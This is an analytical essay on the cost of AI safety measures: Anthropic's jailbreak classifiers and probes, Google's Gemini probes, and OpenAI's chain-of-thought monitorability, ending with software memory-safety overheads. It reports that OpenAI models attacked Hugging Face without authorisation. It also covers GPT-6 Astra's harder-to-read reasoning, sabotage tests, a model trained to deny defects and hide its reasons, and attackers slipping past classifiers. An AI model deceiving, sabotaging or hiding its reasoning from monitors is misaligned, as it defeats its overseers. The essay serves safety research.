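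## Making safety classifiers cheap enough to run on all traffic

Companies have published more about the overhead of safety classifiers, the separate models that check a chatbot's requests and answers, than about how much performance their models lose through alignment training. Since early 2025 Anthropic has reported how much computation successive versions of its classifiers need, how much traffic they block and how well they resist attack. These classifiers are the clearest documented case of a safeguard whose overhead limited its use until engineers reduced that overhead.

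### The first Constitutional Classifiers

People keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get an aligned model to answer dangerous requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) focuses on universal jailbreaks, which work on almost every question in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and an attacker without expertise would need reliable help with most of them.

Anthropic began with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model wrote example requests and answers of each kind, and Anthropic trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

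In a programme that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype without finding one. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, and running its classifiers took a lot of compute because they were built from the same model they guarded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic admitted that such a system "might not be practical to deploy".

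For the next version, Sharma and colleagues used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and greatly expanded the list of permitted content. This version, which covered only chemical weapons, increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The rise in refusals amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, too few to be statistically significant, so the often-quoted 0.38 is a rough figure.

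In 2025 Sharma and colleagues presented these two numbers as evidence that the classifiers were viable to deploy. A year later Cunningham and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, cited the same numbers as the reason deployment had been limited. By then the team had a system that needed a small fraction of the computation, which probably made the old overhead look worse. Cunningham and colleagues don't name any model that went without classifiers because of the overhead.

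### What Anthropic deployed in May 2025

Anthropic started using the classifiers before it had reduced the computing power they needed. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promises stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached that threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards it added, known as ASL-3, which centered on real-time classifiers. The company expected the classifiers to add "only moderate compute overhead" but gave no figure.

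At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic said that the measures were not meant to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or to hide single facts that anyone can look up. Customers with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption. Anthropic also ran more powerful classifiers after the conversation, when no user is waiting for the result. These can detect an attack that the real-time classifiers missed, but they cannot prevent it.

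Overhead affected the strength of the protection as well as its scope. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the classifiers in production were smaller than the ones that outsiders had attacked in a public challenge, and the company tuned them to make fewer false refusals. It warned that they might therefore be less robust. They blocked 98.3% of recorded attacks from an earlier bounty programme, compared with 93.1% for an older system, but this test did not measure how well they would withstand attackers who adapted to them.

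The same report interprets the policy as not requiring measures with "disproportionate costs relative to their benefits". Anthropic expected that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten, and considered this good enough. A stricter reading would have required more computation, more refusals or a delay. The policy gave the company considerable discretion over how much protection to provide for Opus 4, though little over whether to protect it at all.

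The report also describes a trade-off between protection and false refusals. When Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of newly discovered attacks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. But the classifier also wrongly blocked 21.5% of questions on a test of graduate-level biology, up from 17.9%, so a system that refuses very little traffic overall can still block about one in five questions from a biologist.

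### Checking requests and answers together

Attackers soon learned to exploit the separation between the two classifiers. Some split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, and others had the model answer in code words that a classifier could not interpret without seeing the request. These attacks also made the model less capable, lowering Claude Opus 4's score on a science test from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in another. But the drop varied so much that attackers could probably find a method that preserved more of the model's ability.

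Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which checks the answer in the context of the request. Red-teamers, people Anthropic rewards for breaking its safeguards, then found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often per attempt. But the new classifier needed 50% more computation than the pair, because a model the size of Haiku now had to process the answers too, which a smaller model had done before.

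### A cheap check before an expensive one

The next step was a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. The cheap classifier can afford many false alarms, because a false alarm leads to a second check and not to a refusal. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the cost per exchange as

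total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of traffic that goes on to the second stage. In Anthropic's cascade the first stage costs about a third as much as the second, and f is about 10%. If the second stage costs 1 unit, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43. The cascade therefore costs about 43% of what it would cost to run the second stage on all traffic.

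The whole system used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier, but the cascade accounted for the smaller part of that reduction. Cunningham and colleagues also built the second stage from a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and made the software more efficient. Together, these two changes cut computation to a third, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, slightly less than the 2.3 calculated from the rounded figures above.

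The first stage accounted for 0.33 of the remaining 0.43 units of compute, or 77%. Even if it had passed nothing on, the total would have fallen only to 0.33. To save much more, Anthropic needed a first stage that used far less compute.

### Probes

Language models already compute most of what a classifier needs. As a model processes each token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations, which carry information about the text so far. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks.

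For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, the probe takes one multiplication and one addition per activation, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A small external classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many, because it processes the text from scratch instead of reusing activations the main model has already computed.

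Training the probe was harder than running it because Anthropic's labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score each token as the model writes. Suppose two conversations open with the same chemistry question and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most of the weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so the opening hardly counts. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens so that a single odd word wouldn't set off an alarm.

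The probe missed only about 1.4% of attacks in a set of about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers. It did better than the cascade's old first stage and almost as well as the classifier based on Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions than either, which would be a serious fault if it worked alone. The two kinds of classifier tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either kind alone.

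In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the Haiku-based classifier. The score for those exchanges is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier.

Cascades have a weakness that a single classifier does not. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that an attacker who gets a prompt past the first stage never has to get it past the second. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its answers, which would make a probe a good first stage. The early study did not test this against people attacking the probes directly, but the later one did, with more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming.

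### Comparing the four systems

The table gives computation relative to Anthropic's later rebuild of the original pair of classifiers. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Model guarded | Relative computation | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
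|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Computation fell by a factor of about 40 from the exchange classifier to the final system, which is too large a drop to be a measurement error. All four systems covered the same broad field of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so Anthropic did not achieve the reduction by dropping subjects.

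The evidence on robustness is weaker because red-teamers found so few vulnerabilities. At the two-stage cascade's rate, they would have found 1.7 in the final round. They found one, so the last improvement could easily be chance. The three later systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the original pair. It is fairly safe to conclude that the final system is no easier to break than the first, though it uses a small fraction of the compute. However, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and a lot of work.

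Anthropic reports that the final system cut the refusal rate by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The first row of the table suggests that most of this drop did not come from cascades or probes, since the original design refused only 0.073% of traffic when Anthropic rebuilt it with new thresholds. The final system refuses slightly more traffic than the two before it, about 0.05% compared with 0.036% for the cascade. The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system ran on real traffic alongside the product so that Anthropic could measure what it would flag.

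If the original pair added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, a system that needs 3.5% as much computation as that pair adds about 0.8%. Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% is consistent with this, but it is for Claude Opus 4 traffic, while the system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the 23.7% applied to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same classifier adds a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model, so the overhead on a small, cheap model could be well above 1%. For example, if checking a request costs a tenth of a cent, that adds 1% to a request that costs ten cents and 5% to one that costs two.

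### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind built on Anthropic's early work on probes and found large savings with Gemini, so the savings don't seem to be specific to Claude. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They note that monitoring every conversation with a second, equally capable model could double running costs.

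Their cascade uses two thresholds. The probe allows requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model instructed to look for attacks. The cascade made slightly fewer errors than using Flash on every request, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The saving is clear, but the gain in accuracy is uncertain because the error bars are wide.

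Long inputs were the main difficulty. Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once, enough for several software projects, and an attacker can hide a short request in all that text. A simple probe averages its score over the entire input, so 200 harmful tokens in an input of 900,000 make up only about 0.02% of the average and barely change the score. In tests, a simple averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks in long inputs, and a more advanced attention probe missed 88%.

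A possible remedy is to use the highest score anywhere in the input instead of the average, but a long input then gives the probe hundreds of thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. One version of this design flagged 82% of harmless long inputs. Kramár and colleagues settled on a probe that averages scores over ten-token windows and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of attacks in long inputs and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless inputs. Training an attention probe directly on long inputs worked about as well but took 22 times the resources, because the activations did not fit in the memory of Google's chips.

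Attackers who adapt can still get past these classifiers. When another language model rewrote the attacks to disguise them, the chosen probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and cite research suggesting that it may be impossible to do so. Google put probes into the public versions of Gemini anyway. They are one of several layers of defence, and they take so little compute that they are worth running even though they miss some attacks.

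The probes' thresholds were chosen to minimise a formula in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, which shows how much false refusals matter to a developer. This weighting is reasonable when almost all traffic is harmless, since even a tiny false-alarm rate affects far more people than there are attackers. But however little computation the probe needs, the developer deliberately lets some attacks through to avoid annoying its customers. The chosen probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests in the test set and 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. These figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, which comes from live traffic and a different subject.

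OpenAI uses a cascade too. Cunningham and colleagues quote its description of the safeguards for GPT-5, in which a fast classifier first decides whether a conversation is related to biology. If it is, a more compute-intensive classifier judges whether it is dangerous. A topic filter is easier to build than a jailbreak filter, but it also sends harmless biology conversations, such as students' homework questions, to the second classifier.

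### Whether low overhead depends on narrow coverage

All of these systems cover only a few subjects. A classifier for biological weapons doesn't check for fraud or harassment, so the developer has to rely on other safeguards for those, including the model's own training. Low overhead would be less impressive if it were possible only because the classifiers don't check for most kinds of harm.

Computation probably no longer keeps coverage narrow. If Anthropic ran ten separate systems like its final one, each for a different subject, the ten probes together would need fewer than 4 million operations per token, about a two-thousandth of what a small external classifier needs. If each probe sent a different 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, the total overhead would rise from about 1% to about 10%, less than half that of the original classifiers. Refusals would rise from 0.05% to 0.5% of traffic,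 more than the original classifiers' 0.38%. With wider coverage, false refusals would therefore become a problem again before computation did.

Anthropic's results fit this estimate. With a constitution covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Sharma and colleagues' improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on live traffic, several times the 0.38 percentage points for chemical weapons alone.

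A larger test came in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model's classifiers covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic says they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but gives no exact rate. A session can contain many requests, so this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier rates. If the average session had 20 requests and each affected session had one that triggered a classifier, a 5% session rate would equal 0.25% of requests, five times the December system's rate. The true rate could be much lower.

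Anthropic made these false alarms less damaging to the product by having a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead of Fable 5 when a classifier triggers. The user is told about the switch. Someone with a harmless question about their blood test therefore still gets an answer rather than a refusal.

Anthropic also accepted more false alarms so that it could release a model sooner. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In Leike's terms, it accepted a higher performance tax to avoid a time-to-deployment tax. By August it had rewritten the constitution with advice from experts and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 still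 could not help with virology, toxicology or molecule design, so professional biologists had little use for it without special access.

Making the classifiers precise took a lot of engineering time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of people working on the cybersecurity safeguards in the month before the launch by moving staff from other teams. As a safety margin, it set the classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops that method more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

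Anthropic now routinely checks all traffic. It says that Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, run classifiers on every request. The security company NeuralTrust reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, uses the design from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in which a probe checks all traffic and a language model checks the conversations the probe flags. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model's classifiers trigger 85% less often than Fable 5's. He connects the lower rate with Anthropic's decision not to train Opus 5 in cyberattack skills, which leaves less to guard.

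Anthropic published the low-overhead design in January and extended its classifiers to new subjects in June, which suggests that lower overhead led to wider coverage. But its stated reasons for covering more of biology were that well-resourced attackers might want the model's help and that models had become better at real laboratory science. It did not mention classifier overhead. Low-overhead probes made it practical to check all traffic, and Anthropic had more reason to tolerate the false alarms because models had become more dangerous. Since overhead fell and the expected benefit rose in the same months, the record doesn't show how much each contributed.

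## The cost of keeping a model's reasoning readable

A developer has to add a safety classifier to a system and pay to run it, but a reasoning model already writes a chain of thought that a person or another model can check for signs of misbehaviour. The overhead of keeping this protection is the efficiency the developer would gain by switching to a design that writes less. This overhead rises whenever researchers find a more efficient way for models to reason.

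### Why written reasoning helps oversight

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much reasoning it can do before it has to write something. So on harder problems, it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk he gave while at OpenAI, gives this as one reason monitoring works. He adds that models struggle to keep information out of their reasoning even when told to.

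Reading the reasoning helps most when a model's actions are ambiguous. If a model does badly on a test, its answers alone can't show whether it lacked the ability or failed on purpose. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without authorisation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …*).

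The written reasoning doesn't have to be complete for a monitor to follow it. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4, a step the monitor can fill in. But some misbehaviour leaves no trace in the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, acknowledges that monitoring written reasoning misses some cases, as every other known monitoring method does.

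Each token a model writes requires another pass through the model, and a chain of thought can be thousands of tokens long. In a hypothetical example, a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 250-token answer. The reasoning makes up 95% of the output, and at 100 tokens a second the user waits 50 seconds for the answer to begin. If the model could reach the same answer with 500 tokens of reasoning, it would write 86% fewer tokens and the wait would fall to five seconds.

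### The monitorability tax

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tried to measure how much readable reasoning helps. OpenAI built 13 evaluations with 24 environments, in which one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. In some evaluations, the task includes an added hint, and the monitor must say whether the hint changed the first model's answer. In others, the monitor must say which of several known methods the model used to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a coding task.

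In its basic form, the main score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor.

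OpenAI trained models of different sizes, using a hundredfold range of computation for their initial training. It gave them the same reinforcement learning and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned for longer could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, but it used more computation per answer. OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax.

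The tax can take the form of extra computation or lost capability. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, and one with 100 billion parameters needs 8,000. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the large model uses 800 trillion operations and the small one uses 1,600 trillion. In Leike's unit, the tax is 100%. With 1,600 trillion operations, the large model could generate 2,000 tokens and would probably produce a somewhat better answer. The tax is then the difference in quality between that answer and the small model's. OpenAI described this loss of capability as small in its announcement but gave no percentage.

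OpenAI trained each size only once, and the medium-sized model was noticeably off the trend, so chance may explain some of the differences. The capability tests covered mathematics, science and coding, which were similar to the training tasks, and the trade-off could be worse on other tasks. The study also left out waiting time. In the example, the small model would take twice as long as the large one even if it generated each token four times as fast.

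OpenAI also tested a method that uses less compute, which is to ask the model follow-up questions about what it did and monitor the reasoning it writes in reply. This improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short, though OpenAI describes these results as preliminary. A developer can limit these questions to suspicious cases, much as a cascade sends only suspicious traffic to its second stage.

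### Three ways to write less

The simplest way to shorten reasoning is to penalise length during training. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, did this to GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model. The model answered each question eight times, and if all eight answers were correct, the longer ones lost part of their reward:

reward = 1 − (length − median length) / (maximum length − median length)

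Responses at or below the median length kept the full reward of 1. If the median was 600 tokens and the longest response had 1,000, an 800-token response got 0.5.

After 200 training steps with this particular penalty, the median chain of thought on GPQA's science questions had shrunk by two-thirds, from 681 tokens to 230. The model also became harder to monitor. Another model graded how complete and understandable its reasoning was, and the average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Accuracy also fell, from 50% to 44% on GPQA and from 78% to 59% on AIME's competition mathematics.

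A more radical approach replaces the written reasoning with internal states. After each step, the model feeds the list of numbers from its last layer back in as the next input, without turning it into a word. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics problems. The version with written reasoning got 62% right, two versions with hidden reasoning got about 56%, and a version with no reasoning got 26%. Hidden reasoning takes far fewer steps than written reasoning, but at this model size it is somewhat less accurate on mathematics.

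Recurrent depth, or looping, keeps the written reasoning but lets the model do more computation per token by passing each token through the same block of layers several times. Running 32 layers twice gives the model as many steps per token as running 64 layers once, with half as many layers to store. Kahn reports that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but doesn't name the studies behind this figure.

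Looping alone doesn't remove the chain of thought. Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, points out that looping adds computation before each token, just as extra layers do. A model that computes more before each token may need to write fewer tokens, but a larger model without looping would have the same effect.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. 0dev's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Clarifies Model Opacity Concerns and Computation Depth*, a short news item, reports Pachocki's statement that a token goes through less than twice as many steps in Astra as in the 2023 model GPT-4. The LessWrong post *How concerned should we be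 about Astra's recurrent …* guesses from this that Astra uses three or four loops.

GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in how much the model's chain of thought reveals. Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse with Astra for most reasoning lengths, and monitors that saw everything generally did worse too. Monitors that saw only actions did better, though OpenAI attributes the improvement in some tests to quirks of those tests rather than to a more transparent model.

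Most of the loss in monitorability comes from Astra writing less. At the same medium effort setting, its chains of thought are much shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty, and its monitorability score was lower in almost every environment. The difference mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, although Astra remained harder to monitor in two environments. The shorter chains also give customers faster responses and use fewer tokens. Running Astra at a higher effort setting would recover much of the lost monitorability, but the extra tokens would cost more.

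Two other measurements got worse. OpenAI tests how well a model obeys instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase letters, because a model with this control might also be able to hide things. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra obeyed 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra can also do much harder tasks without written reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, suggest that the length of the tasks it can do this way, measured by how long a person would need, has grown about tenfold. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the test problems in training, which would inflate the estimate.

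The loss is partial. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage in a test, a sensitive monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions caught almost every case.

### Disagreement about the cause

OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes to Astra's architecture did not cause the model's greater control over its own reasoning, and fairly confident that it did not train the reasoning directly to any significant extent. In the system card, the first claim is only about control. Korbak went further and said that a jump in intelligence caused the fall in overall monitorability. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* also reports this explanation.

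*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives three reasons why OpenAI can no longer rely as much on reading chains of thought. First, better initial training makes models smarter even when they write nothing. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, they increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise those messages, which makes it harder to keep training pressure off the reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra's greater control over its reasoning was correlated with its greater ability to manage without written reasoning.

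The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater capability explains much of the decline but can't explain all of it. The drop was larger than the trend across earlier models would predict, and apparently nobody had forecast it. OpenAI reported in March that reinforcement learning made models worse at controlling their reasoning, but Astra got better at it during that stage of training. The post suggests that recurrent depth contributed a little, and that Astra's training data may have included many descriptions of AI companies monitoring chains of thought. It also notes that the decline is concentrated in tests where a model might have something to hide.

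The last point is weaker than it seems, because OpenAI found that the gap closes in several of those tests when the chains are equally long. The change in the effect of reinforcement learning is harder to dismiss, and OpenAI says it is still investigating. Outsiders can't determine how much the loops matter, because that would require comparing two versions of Astra that differ only in their loops.

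The overhead depends heavily on who is right. If the loops caused the decline, OpenAI could reverse it by giving up some efficiency. If better initial training caused it, the only sure way to avoid it would have been to build a less capable model, and no commercial developer is likely to do that. Pachocki nevertheless expects that confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit how fast AI in general can advance.

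### Training a model to be easier to monitor

Developers may be able to regain some monitorability without giving up all the savings. Anwar and colleagues retrained their shortened models with a reward for reasoning that makes the answer predictable. The model writes several chains of thought for the same question, each followed by an answer. The training then compares how probable an answer is after its own chain with how probable it is on average after all of them:

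reward = log(probability after its own chain) − log(average probability after all the chains)

The full version also divides by the length of the answer. If an answer has a probability of 80% after its own chain and 40% on average, the difference in log probability is log 2, or about 0.69. If the answer is equally likely whatever the model writes, the reward is zero, because the reasoning doesn't help predict the answer. Another penalty discourages the model from changing which answers follow from a given chain, to keep it from developing a private code. Training doesn't use a monitor, so the model has no particular one to learn to fool.

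On GPQA, this retraining recovered 56% of the monitorability lost to the length penalty and kept 80% of the token savings. On AIME, it recovered 24% and kept 73%. The size of the recovery is uncertain, because the appendix gives a GPQA monitorability score of 3.47 for what seems to be the same retrained model, slightly below its 3.48 before retraining.

The measured loss of capability is close to zero. When Anwar and colleagues applied the method to the original model, accuracy on GPQA went from 50.4% to 50.8% at a mild setting and 49.6% at a stronger one. On AIME, it rose from 77.9% to 78.3% at the mild setting and 80.8% at the stronger one. The shortened models mostly improved as well.

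The overhead is longer reasoning. On GPQA, the original model's chains of thought grew by 14% at the mild setting and by about 60%, from 71 sentences to 115, at the stronger one. The shortened model's median rose 35%, from 230 tokens to 311, which is still less than half of the original 681. A developer who has already shortened a model's reasoning might accept that increase.

Another experiment started with a customer-service model that had learned to deny product defects and hide its reasons. Retraining cut the denials from 56% of cases to 25%, and a monitor caught 93% of the rest, up from 40%. But the researchers had created all of these faults deliberately, in models much weaker than Astra. A model's control over its own reasoning had roughly doubled under the length penalty, even after they adjusted for length, and the method did not reduce it.

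### Monitoring reasoning that nobody can read

Developers would have little reason to accept the overhead of written reasoning if a monitor could read a model's internal states as well as it reads text. Ferreira and colleagues tested this by putting the correct answer in a question and asking monitors whether the model had relied on it. Probes that read the model's activations as it gave its answer worked most consistently, whether the reasoning was written, hidden or absent. Monitors trained on translations of the hidden states into text worked about as well on mathematics, but not on general questions.

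This is encouraging for developers who want to use hidden reasoning, because probes take little computation. But the models were tiny, and the researchers trained each probe to detect one known behaviour. People can read a chain of thought without knowing what they are looking for, as the Hugging Face investigators did. Pachocki thinks there could be great value in combining the two kinds of monitoring.

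Looped models may be somewhat easier to inspect than other kinds of hidden reasoning. A commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent …* tested Ouro, a small looped model that can produce a word after any loop. More than 95% of the time, every loop gave the same word, so a monitor could focus on the few words that changed. The commenter warned that many of these changes affected only the phrasing, and that seeing what changed doesn't necessarily show why it changed.

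### What developers have promised

No AI company seems to have publicly promised to give up a more efficient design in order to keep reasoning readable. OpenAI comes closest with its limit on recurrent depth in Astra, but it hasn't said how much the limit reduced efficiency. The loss may have been small. According to a literature summary that an AI model prepared for the writer of the same LessWrong post, the largest published looped model, with 20 billion parameters, uses only two loops, and a small number of loops currently seems to make the best use of computation. If so, OpenAI may have chosen a similar depth even without the limit.

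Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI also aims to avoid strong training pressure on chains of thought and will publish monitorability results for new frontier reasoning models as long as monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. In the system card, OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but, as Gizmodo points out, it doesn't define the limit.

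OpenAI also gave up a product feature when it hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Pachocki writes that it did this mainly to avoid pressure to train the reasoning to look presentable. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since hiding the reasoning made the model harder for competitors to copy.

Several of the critics Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard with technical specifications. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a possible basis for one by measuring how many steps in a row a model can compute without writing anything down. Redwood wants companies to disclose how much hidden reasoning their designs allow. Developers can sometimes increase the number of loops after training. Huginn, a research model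 that rarely used 64 loops in training, could run with 64 afterwards. Disclosure could let outsiders see when a company had made such a change, even if the model's written reasoning still looked normal.

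## Does a cost threshold predict adoption? Software security and text watermarks

Developers have been adding safeguards to language models for only a few years, but the makers of operating systems and browsers have spent decades deciding which defences against hackers are worth a slower product. Security researchers have looked for a rule that explains those decisions. In *SoK* (2013), Szekeres, Payer and colleagues observed that techniques with an overhead "larger than roughly 10% do not tend to gain wide adoption" in production software. If such a threshold held generally, a single benchmark of a new safeguard's overhead would show whether developers were likely to deploy it.

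### Where the 10% figure comes from

The observation concerns programs written in C and C++. These languages don't check that a write to memory stays within the data it is supposed to change. Suppose a program reserves space for a 16-character name and a user enters 40 characters. The extra 24 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. This may include the return address, where the processor continues when the current function ends, so an attacker who picks the right characters can take over the program.

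Rewriting billions of lines of existing code in safer languages is unrealistic, so researchers have looked for protections that a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, can add automatically. One of the lowest-overhead protections is the stack canary, a random number that the compiler places between a function's data and its return address. An overflow that runs from the data to the return address changes the number, which the program checks just before the function ends. This usually slows a program by less than 1% and works with existing code. Canaries spread widely even though they stop only some attacks. They don't stop an attacker who can write directly to the return address without overwriting the canary.

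SoftBound, a research system, protects far more. For every pointer (a variable that holds a memory address), it records the lowest and highest addresses the pointer may use, and it checks these bounds each time the program uses the pointer to access memory. Its designers proved that this catches every out-of-bounds access if the whole program is protected. But it increased running time by 67% on average, or by 116% when combined with a companion system that catches the use of memory after the program has released it. Neither system came into wide use.

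The table gives some of the defences that Szekeres and colleagues compared.

| Defence | Average overhead | Highest overhead | In use by 2013 | Main compatibility problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking data as non-executable | 0% | 0% | Yes | Programs that generate code as they run |
| Stack canaries | 0% | 5% | Yes | None |
| Shadow stack (a second copy of return addresses) | 5% | 12% | No | Error handling |
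| Loading the whole program at a random address (32-bit) | 10% | 26% | No | Needs relocatable code |
| Control-flow integrity (restricting where a program can jump) | 16% | 45% | No | Existing libraries |
| Baggy Bounds Checking | 60% | 127% | No | None |
| SoftBound | 67% | 150% | No | Existing libraries |

The full comparison covers 14 techniques. The four in use each had an average overhead that rounds to zero, and the other ten averaged between 5% and 116%. The data therefore fit a threshold of 2% as well as one of 10%. Szekeres and colleagues mention that some people put the limit at 5%, a view supported by the rules of a Microsoft security contest. The overheads are also rough, because they come from the tools' own developers, who tested different programs on different machines.

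Nine of the ten unused techniques had compatibility problems as well as higher overhead. Szekeres and colleagues say control-flow integrity was not adopted because of compatibility problems, and they consider its overhead fairly low. The tenth technique, Baggy Bounds Checking, had no listed compatibility problem, so it is better evidence that speed matters.

The most convincing case is address randomization, which loads code at unpredictable addresses so that attackers can't find it. On 32-bit Linux systems, randomizing shared libraries added almost no overhead, but randomizing the main program as well slowed programs by about 10%. The developers of most Linux distributions randomized the libraries but not the main program.

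Developers tolerate much higher overhead when users don't experience it. AddressSanitizer, which finds memory errors, slows programs by 73%, and Valgrind's Memcheck makes them about ten times slower. Both were among the most widely used tools of their kind because programmers run them during testing and ship the program without them.

### How Google made bounds checks affordable

Google later found a form of bounds checking that it could run almost everywhere. *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) reports that the checks slowed Google's services by an average of 0.30%, less than 1/200 of SoftBound's overhead. The two figures come from different programs, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

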